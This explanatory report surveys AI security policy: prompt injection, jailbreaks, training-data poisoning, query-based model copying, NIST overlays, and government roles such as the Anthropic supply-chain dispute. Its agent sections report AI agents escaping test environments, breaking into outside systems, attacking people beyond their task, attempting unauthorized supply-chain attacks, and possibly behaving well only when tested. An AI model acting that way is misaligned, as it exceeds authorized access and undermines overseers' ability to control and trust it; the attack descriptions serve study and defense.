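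An ordinary company can also use one ISL4 measure. It can give different teams slightly different versions of a sensitive document, with a harmless change to a setting in each. If one version turns up at a competitor, the company knows which team to investigate.

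## Which AI security problems does defense practice leave unsolved?

Walls, clearances and air gaps control who can reach a system, but several attacks on AI don't require unauthorized access. An attacker can put text where a model will read it, ask the model questions as a paying customer, or publish web pages that end up in its training data. The owner opened these channels on purpose and can't close them without making the model much less useful.

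### Instructions hidden in ordinary data

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any documents it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read. In an attack that security researchers call prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in an email or web page, and the model may carry it out using whatever access its user has given it.

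Attackers could once exploit a similar weakness in databases by typing commands into web forms. Programmers largely fixed it by making the database treat whatever people typed as data. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely, because models don't separate instructions from data internally.

Classified networks screen incoming files mainly for malware and wrong classification markings, and hostile text written in ordinary English need not contain either. The signed-code rule in the SL5 Standard doesn't help much either, because the text is not a program. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require outside data to stay in an isolated staging area until it has passed automated screening and human review. This quarantine is a sensible precaution, but it depends on reliable detection of hostile content, which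 they admit "remains an open research problem." They also say the best current measures are not enough against sophisticated attackers.

Published defenses have often been weaker than their reported results suggested. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defenses against prompt injection and similar manipulation. Most of the defenses' inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. DoD's red-team results have a similar limitation.

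Limiting what a deceived model can do looks more promising than detecting every deception. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues split the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan. The other reads the untrusted documents but cannot take any action. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any step that would send it where it should not go. On a standard set of office-style tasks, the system completed 77 percent, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected one.

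This approach owes something to defense. In the 1970s the US Air Force paid for research on computers that could hold information at several classification levels, and the resulting rules also label data and restrict where it may flow. But this approach still needs someone to write sensible rules for each task, and hidden text can make a summary false even if it cannot cause the summary to be sent to a stranger.

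### Talking a model out of its restrictions

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with breaking into a network, and often check questions and answers with separate filters. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets past these safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested more than 30 leading models and found that jailbreaks still worked on all of them, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates "universal" jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Universal jailbreaks work for many forbidden requests.

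Defenses have improved since then. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests for hacking requests, its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5 percent, up from 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 50 percent after eight attempts and 83 percent after 20. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, so these figures only roughly illustrate why a high refusal rate can still be too low.

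The coded locks on nuclear weapons limit repeated guessing by disabling the weapon after too many wrong codes. An AI company can suspend an account, but a state can open new ones. Misuse is also harder to identify than a wrong code, because security professionals ask many of the same questions as criminals.

Vetting is the closest thing defense has to a remedy. A company can reserve its model's most dangerous abilities for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, much as need-to-know rules reserve documents for people whose jobs require them. OpenAI already makes its models refuse a wider range of hacking requests from accounts it considers high-risk. Vetting helps against anonymous misuse, but someone who steals a vetted customer's password gets that customer's privileges.

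### Poisoned training data

In October 2025 AISI reported that poisoning training data may be easier than people had believed, based on its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center. The researchers added documents that taught models to produce gibberish whenever they saw a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. An attacker therefore may not need to control a fixed percentage of the training data.

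Human review can't cover material on that scale. The largest models in the experiment trained on about 260 billion tokens. If a document averages 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents, of which about one in a million was poisoned. A reviewer reading one document a minute would need more than 2,000 working years to read them all, and leading models train on far more data. The human review in the SL5 Standard can only be a spot check or a second look at whatever the automated screen flags.

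The experiment tested a fairly harmless behavior in models much smaller than today's leading ones. It did not show that 250 documents could plant a subtler behavior, such as writing insecure code for one particular customer, or that such a behavior would survive the later training that companies give their models.

Defense buyers guard against tampered parts by approving suppliers and inspecting deliveries. AI companies can do some of this for data they buy or commission, but data from the open web comes from millions of authors with whom they have no contract. In May 2025 the NSA and its partners in several countries advised organizations to record where their AI data came from and to protect it with digital signatures. Signatures reveal changes made to a file after it was signed, but not false or malicious data that was already in it.

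### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can train its own model on another model's answers without access to the weights, so the bandwidth caps and shielded racks that protect the weights don't prevent this kind of copying. The SL5 Standard's ban on public access would prevent most of it, but a company that sells its model still has to give customers answers that could be used for training.

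In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A limit on each account would have caught little, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across many accounts. A US Navy supplier had a comparable problem in 2018, when hackers stole files that were individually unclassified but arguably classified when combined.

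Anthropic could count only the campaigns it noticed, so the figures don't show how well its detection works. Stronger identity checks and shared warnings between companies would make copying harder but would not end it, because a determined buyer can pay real people to ask the questions. The copy is usually worse than the original, but it may be good enough to erase much of the lead the owner paid for.

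### What the US standards agency is adding

NIST is trying to extend its SP 800-53 catalog to AI with what it calls overlays, which are lists of the controls relevant to one kind of system, with guidance on applying them. Waters (2025) reported in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* that the plan covered risks from generative models, autonomous agents, and older predictive systems.

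NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes five planned overlays: for chatbots and similar assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The title uses "Super Intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order told agencies to write that instead of "Artificial Intelligence." More than a year after the project began, its page listed a concept paper and an outline of the overlay for predictive systems. NIST had not yet released the overlays for assistants and agents, which are the systems most exposed to prompt injection.

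NIST (2026) explains that the outline assumes an organization already has the controls for "moderate"-impact systems, and invites suggestions for a different starting point. The government also has stricter controls for high-impact systems. An AI company defending itself against foreign intelligence services would presumably need to start with those or with something stricter.

A draft on data center security, SP 800-239, is further along. In that draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) started from earlier security work on supercomputers and looked for threats and gaps specific to the machines that train and run AI. Comments closed in late September. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the draft to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. Wiley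 describes the draft's recommendations as basic. The draft should be most useful for protecting infrastructure, but even perfect data center security would not stop a model from following malicious instructions on a web page.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has surveyed the most widely used security standards, including SP 800-53, for assumptions that fail when applied to AI. Among other things, it examined where a system enforces its rules. A defender can enforce a rule against a stolen password at the login screen, but whether a hidden instruction works depends on how the model interprets the text after every outer check has let it through. An overlay can require filters, logs and approval steps around the model, but it can't make the model's interpretation reliable.

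### The military's own experience with AI

DoD uses commercial chatbots and has no secure ones of its own to share with AI companies. In December 2025, it began offering commercial models to about three million people through GenAI.mil, starting with a version of Google's Gemini. The department therefore inherits most of the weaknesses of the companies it would be advising, though it can restrict who uses the models and which networks they run on.

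Public evidence on how well DoD secures its AI is thin, and some of it is old. In 2020 the department's inspector general audited AI projects at military organizations and contractors and found that some did not enforce strong passwords, check their networks for unusual activity or scan them for vulnerabilities. GAO found the same ordinary failures in weapon systems, and they have little to do with AI. Practices may have improved since, but the audit is no evidence that military AI projects start from a higher standard than other military programs.

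Tests of the models themselves are more recent. In January 2025 DoD's chief AI office reported on a trial in which more than 200 people, including military clinicians, looked for faults in chatbots meant to summarize medical notes and give medical advice. They recorded over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. The total combines security flaws with other kinds of errors, so it doesn't show what an enemy could have done. DARPA has also started a program, SABER, to build a red team for battlefield AI, because researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on such systems in laboratories.

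Congress responded to this gap in the defense bill it passed in December 2025. It told DoD to write a department-wide AI security policy that covers prompt injection, jailbreaks and the copying of models. It also called for DoD's AI suppliers to meet security requirements built on existing programs such as CMMC, which DoD has since partly suspended.

Meanwhile, the pressure to deploy has grown. In January 2026 Hegseth set a goal of giving troops the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A month is long enough to rerun a standard set of tests but much shorter than DOT&E's longest red-team operations. If testers keep to the deadline, the department will use each new model before learning much about how it fails under attack.

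### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent can run programs, move files and send messages without a person approving each step, so it needs passwords and permissions much as an employee does. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend, or that an outsider has taken over, as a distinct kind of insider. Their first draft contains no measures specifically for misaligned models, but they expect the defenses against foreign states to protect against much of the danger.

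In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. In most of the cases, including OpenAI's, the models got in through basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Better basic security, of the kind GAO's weapon testers repeatedly found missing, would have stopped some of these intrusions.

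Even AISI, a government body that specializes in these tests, has lost control of agents during them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI staff gave agents internet access so that the agents would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real people and systems outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring the tests as they ran, and redesigned them before resuming most of its work in the autumn. Restricting access and monitoring activity are standard insider controls, and the NSA struggled to finish putting comparable ones in place for its own staff after Snowden's leaks.

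Some controls for human insiders carry over to agents much better than others.

| Control | How it applies to an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Background check | An agent has no past to investigate, so developers test its behavior instead, and each new version needs testing again |
| Need to know | Software can grant access for a single task and withdraw it afterward |
| Two-person rule | A human can approve risky steps, but a second copy of the same model may share the first copy's faults |
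| Monitoring | Computers can record every action, though an agent produces far more than people can read |
| Threat of prison | No known effect |

Testing is a weak substitute for a background check if the agent can tell that it is in a test. In April 2026 AISI described placing an agent in a sealed-off environment on its research platform. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can learn this much about its surroundings might behave well only while it believes it is being tested.

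A newer version of a model can also behave worse than earlier ones. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. An agency would not assume that a cleared employee's replacement was equally trustworthy, and an AI company has the same reason to recheck an agent's permissions whenever it updates the model.

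Human approval also gets harder as agents speed up. Requiring two officers to launch a missile is practical because launches are extremely rare. An engineer who has to approve hundreds of agent actions a day will start to approve them without reading them, like the weapon operators who learned to ignore an alarm that was always red. The two-person rule therefore suits only the few actions that could do lasting damage, such as copying weights, changing access rights or opening a connection to the internet.

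### AI as the attacker

AISI measures hacking ability on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, which was small and poorly defended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest range without human help in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

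Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack a test network, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, at an estimated computing cost of $50. This is more impressive than success in most hacking tests because nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The designers had analyzed the likely threats to the network and put its design through a security review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and many real companies do less.

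But the network had no security team watching it, a setup error gave the model a head start, and OpenAI's safeguards against hacking requests were off. The lack of a security team may matter most. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." The model averaged 100 percent on Irregular's tests of network attacks but only 52 percent on evading detection, barely more than its predecessor's 51 percent. The two sets of tests used different targets, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that AI has become very good at breaking into networks but is less good at staying hidden. This offers DoD little reassurance, because its defenders often missed human intruders.

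Actual attacks have so far been less inventive. The NCSC reports more AI-assisted attacks since September but says that none of the weaknesses they exploit is new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers mostly use widely available hacking software with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with access bought from illegal resellers.

Keeping the strongest models away from criminals gives defenders only limited time. AISI found that two recent open models hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this finding does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability. If they do, attackers could have a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra, without safeguards, during 2027.

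Cheap automated attacks could also help defenders by easing DoD's shortage of skilled red teams. At $50 a run, attacking a network daily would cost about $18,000 a year, and even at ten times that price it would be cheap compared with a human team. These attacks would find weaknesses such as default passwords, but they would not replace the people who plan long espionage campaigns or talk their way past guards.

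### When patches arrive faster than anyone can test them

AI also helps software makers find their own flaws, and they are now issuing fixes at a record rate. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in a speech that large technology companies were repairing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that developers had patched more than a thousand in a month in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so anyone who delays installing it becomes easier to attack.

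After the December test, the NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and patching within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Defense organizations can't easily patch that quickly, because testing a patch for a weapon can take months.

Hurrying also has risks. On November 17, 2026, NSA Net, the agency's classified internal network, failed intermittently. Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, reported that the NSA staggered arrivals at its Maryland headquarters and had closed the site to most employees by evening. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to maintenance involving PHP, a common programming language. A source told Matishak that classified national security work continued throughout. *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar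 say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the network appeared to be working again by November 20.

AI's role in the outage is uncertain. The Washington Sun reported that the NSA and bank executives had told members of Congress that fixes for flaws found by AI caused the recent outages. In *AI May Be Breaking Everything Because It’s Finding Too Many Things*, Gil (2026) quotes a congressional official saying that organizations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle. Matishak wrote that nobody had yet established whether a person or an AI found the PHP flaw. Either way, the case shows that a classified network can depend on the same software as an ordinary website and has to keep up with the same patches.

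Isolating a network gives its owner some extra time to patch a flaw, since an attacker on the internet can't reach the flaw directly. The owner can install the patch on a few machines first, watch for trouble and then update the rest. The extra time is less useful if the attacker is an insider or an AI agent already running on the network.

An authorization to operate is an approval based on the weaknesses known on the day it is signed, and a few weeks of AI-assisted searching may turn up many more. Requiring a new review before every change would leave known weaknesses unpatched in the meantime, but a bad patch installed without review could shut down the system. DoD's new emphasis on automated, continuous monitoring suits these conditions better than a new authorization every few years, provided that someone has the authority to install or reverse a patch the same day.

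The problem also affects RAND's design for secure AI data centers, whose software is fixed. The builders could use AI to search for flaws before the facility opens, but a better model might find a serious one a year later, and the operators might then have to take the facility offline until they fixed the flaw.

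## Would government involvement make AI companies more secure?

Involving the defense sector is worthwhile if it would protect AI better than AI companies and their cloud providers would without it. In some respects it clearly could, because only a government can arrest a spy or intercept a foreign service's messages. But the government also wants to use AI for its own purposes, which have already brought it into conflict with one of the companies it would be protecting.

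### How secure are AI companies now?

When Anthropic tightened security for its strongest models in May 2025, it said the measures should defeat criminal groups, industrial spies and most other attackers. It excluded states that specifically target the company and insiders with special access to the systems that handle the weights. Its revised safety policy of February 2026 cites RAND's view that SL5 will probably require government help. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework matches more dangerous abilities to higher RAND levels, up to SL4. This is a plan for future models, so it doesn't show how well Google protects its current ones.

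Outside estimates of AI companies' security are rough. In his talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, guessed that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, though a few might have started on SL4 and some were well below the rest. The labs may have improved since then. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force's page, says that current best practice at AI companies falls short of SL5 and will probably still fall short when AI begins to automate AI research.

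Even a well-protected AI company would struggle to prove that it is secure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that AI companies must either secure their data centers like ordinary ones or improvise controls, with no proven way to assess the result.

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup that four former staffers of the Department of Government Efficiency had founded months earlier, sent AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic's systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents took less than 12 hours to get in through outside vendors' sales, personnel and IT software. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

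Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said the agents never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral said it had minimized its access to data.

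If Anthropic's account is right, it had separated its most valuable files from its business software, which is what RAND's lower levels are meant to achieve. But research ideas leak through meeting transcripts and internal messages. The weakness is also common. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) reported that Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, called third-party applications connected to company systems an enormous problem for everyone.

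In the other case, OpenAI found a hidden recording device on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a television in a conference room, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The company put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed an engineer checking behind the television. Agents arrested the engineer on October 9. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data.

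Prosecutors cited the engineer's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reported that they also allege a Saudi military official bought the tickets the engineer's wife and son used to leave the country after the arrest. The engineer's lawyer says the official is a relative by marriage and that the wife left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report. The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting conversations. Prosecutors do not say in the complaint what he might have wanted to do with any recordings.

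OpenAI found the device within days, while most of the known thefts from defense organizations went unnoticed for months. This may have been luck, and a company that finds one microphone could still miss another. Cameras had recorded the engineer near the room about six times that month, though he was not authorized to enter it, and apparently nobody reacted. The entry controls and device bans of a SCIF would have made the bug much harder to plant.

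### The record of the cloud providers

AI companies run many of their models in data centers owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a few other firms, so their security depends partly on those firms.

In May and June 2023, Chinese hackers read the Microsoft-hosted email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The hackers forged logins with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and should have retired years earlier. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and private experts, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and that its security culture was inadequate.

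Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key. It published a likely explanation in September 2023 and corrected it only six months later, after repeated questions from the board. In this case the State Department, a customer, was more vigilant than Microsoft. It discovered the intrusion because it had paid for detailed logs and written its own alert.

The board also found that other large cloud providers had protections Microsoft lacked, such as replacing keys automatically. Google had rebuilt much of its security after Chinese hackers broke into its systems in 2009. Security therefore varies at least as much across the private sector as it does across government, and an AI company's choice of cloud provider may matter as much as its own security rules.

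The public probably would not get a similar report on a theft from an AI company. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

### What only a state can provide

Intelligence on attackers is probably the government's most valuable contribution. An agency that has penetrated a foreign intelligence service may learn that the service has recruited an engineer at an AI company or already has a copy of a model. No company can lawfully collect this intelligence. The government and companies also have to be willing to share what they know with each other. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) notes that the law protecting companies that share threat information with the government lapsed in September 2025, and that Congress then extended it only until September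 30, 2026.

The government can also search homes, arrest suspects and seek prison sentences. In March 2024 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied AI secrets to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026, but he had started copying the files in May 2022, nearly two years before his arrest. Prosecution deters some thieves and can stop a continuing leak, but it can't recover files that have already been stolen.

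The government can vet individuals against its intelligence files. It can also grant a company a facility clearance, which allows the company to do classified work. DoD took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a Top Secret facility clearance. Thiergart argues that the clearance process is too slow for the AI industry, which also employs many foreigners in positions that are hard to refill. According to the American Security Project, no federal rule requires even a basic background check for people who work in AI data centers.

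Defending against a military attack requires armed forces, which are beyond any company's security budget. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in what the American Security Project calls the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI.

Government testers can use classified knowledge of real foreign operations to imitate them. Other agencies can also rely on their approval to accept a system without repeating every check. A shortage of skilled red teams limits how much of this testing the government could offer AI companies.

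### The channels that exist

By December 2026 the government had several ways to help AI companies, nearly all voluntary. The NSA set up an AI Security Center in 2023, which publishes guidance with allied agencies and works with companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models by agreement with their developers. In 2025 it found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, combined with an attack that tricked the model, could let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI kept control of its product and fixed the flaws within one business day, much faster than DoD usually repairs a weapon.

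Standards are still being drafted and discussed. At a July workshop held by NIST (2026), an intelligence official gave the opening remarks, and staff from DoD's supercomputing program helped lead sessions on facilities and on standards. RAND presented a standard for SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and industrial spies. If Thiergart's estimate is still roughly right, SL3 is the next level for most of these companies, so this standard would be useful to them sooner than one for SL5.

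The closest cooperation is on classified networks. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024 and have had special versions, called Claude Gov, since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic delivers each model to DoD or one of its main contractors. DoD and outside cloud companies test the model before anyone uses it operationally, and Anthropic can't see military users' questions.

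This arrangement mainly protects the government's data from the company. It also creates another copy of the weights, whose security depends on the classified network that holds it. It does little to protect the original copy or the company's research, so an AI company could serve the Pentagon for years and still be easy to steal from.

### When "security" meant control of a supplier

In January 2026, Hegseth ordered DoD to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic had dropped most of its restrictions for military customers but refused to drop the ones against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk,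 or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

DoD's main justification was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that such uncertainty is a real operational problem when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of an essential tool.

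Security specialists normally consider availability part of security, meaning that a system works when its owner needs it. A commander who relies on a model in combat therefore has good reason to worry about whether the next version will refuse an order. Two of the three appeals judges seemed to share this worry at the May hearing, where one called AI a "fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

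Anthropic replied that its restrictions existed only in the contract. It had no back door or off switch, and it could not alter a model that DoD had already installed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered to help DoD move to another supplier. DoD had also granted Anthropic its Top Secret facility clearance while the same restrictions were in force.

In August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Lin found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it and had denied it a fair chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and argued only that it did not trust Anthropic. Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted even that argument. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing "I think we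 are very close here." In April the NSA reportedly began using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, two to one, on September 25. It was reviewing the designation under the second law, which covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. That definition of risk is broader than the one in Lin's case, which covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges answered the point about back doors by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that DoD can't keep using old versions forever.

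Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that words such as "sabotage" in the same definition show that Congress meant deliberate deception rather than openly stated contract terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, makes a similar objection on behalf of contractors generally in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

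The damage to Anthropic is smaller than Hegseth first threatened. He had announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Government lawyers later told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to DoD, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

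Whoever wins, Anthropic was designated because of a dispute over who decides how the military uses a model, not because a foreign spy had stolen its weights or might easily do so. An AI company that relied on DoD to guard its data centers would therefore depend on a customer with strong views about what its product should do. The company might accept terms it considered unsafe to keep that protection, or turn down useful help to stay independent. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but the appeals court's ruling makes both more likely.

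### The NSA's reported request

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency reportedly also wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with it. The request came after the companies found weaknesses in widely used encryption and reported them to the government before telling the public.

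Caution makes sense while banks, hospitals and government offices are still changing their encryption. But an agency that also breaks foreign codes would benefit from learning of new flaws early. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favored careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

In their joint statement of December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The NSA thus got some of the secrecy it reportedly wanted without a legal order. Because the request was private, outsiders cannot tell what the agency offered, whether it threatened anything, or what else the companies agreed to.

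### Four ways to divide the work

The government could be involved in AI security to very different degrees. The table compares four arrangements by who would hold the main powers and duties.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who pays | Who can refuse a release | Who answers to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | The company and testers it invites | The company | Its executives | Nobody directly |
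| Binding rules with outside testing | A regulator or testers it approves | The company, partly through fees | The regulator, if the law allows | The regulator, through lawmakers and courts |
| Defense-style contracting | The contractor and the agency buying the model | Taxpayers, through the contract | The agency for its own use, the company for everyone else | The agency's leaders, through Congress, partly in secret |
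| Government-run facilities | Government testers | Taxpayers | The officials in charge | The same officials, through Congress, mostly in secret |

Voluntary standards are the quickest to adopt and revise, and CAISI's work with OpenAI shows that they can fix real flaws. But they can't force a company to spend money on protections that mostly benefit other people. Thiergart suggests rewarding companies indirectly, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations, once they reach a certain security level. Somebody independent would have to verify that level, or companies would have a reason to exaggerate it.

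Civilian nuclear power is a useful precedent for binding rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires private power plants to be able to defeat a specified type of attack, and it stages a mock assault on each plant at least once every three years. The commission can shut a plant down, and fees from operators cover most of its budget. In Britain, the Bank of England has overseen a similar scheme since 2014, in which approved firms attack a bank's live systems using intelligence about real hackers. Neither regulator buys the product of the companies it oversees, so each has less reason than DoD to confuse protecting a company with controlling it.

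American nuclear rules excuse operators from defending against attacks by an enemy state and leave that defense to the government. An AI regulator would probably have to draw a similar line somewhere below SL5. It would also need skilled hackers, whom DoD has struggled to keep. Existing AI laws don't go that far. California requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights but doesn't send anyone to test that security. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models but doesn't specify a level such as SL4.

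Defense-style contracting gives a company access to classified intelligence and a customer that can pay for protections ordinary buyers would not. But while DoD can reject a model for its own networks, it normally has no say over what the company sells to everyone else. DoD is also both customer and tester, and sometimes the company's opponent in court. If a contract ends as Anthropic's did, any security help that came with it could end too.

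Government-run facilities, such as the government-owned data centers in Nevo's plan, would put the most valuable models behind the strongest physical and legal protection. Taxpayers could pay for measures that no company would choose, and nobody would have to release a model early to please investors. But the officials responsible for guarding a model might also want to deploy it, perhaps for the uses that Anthropic refused. Courts would be a weak check on them, since judges usually defer to the executive on national security, as the Washington appeals court did. If a facility's managers concealed a theft, the public might find out only if somebody told a newspaper, as happened with the missing warheads at Minot.
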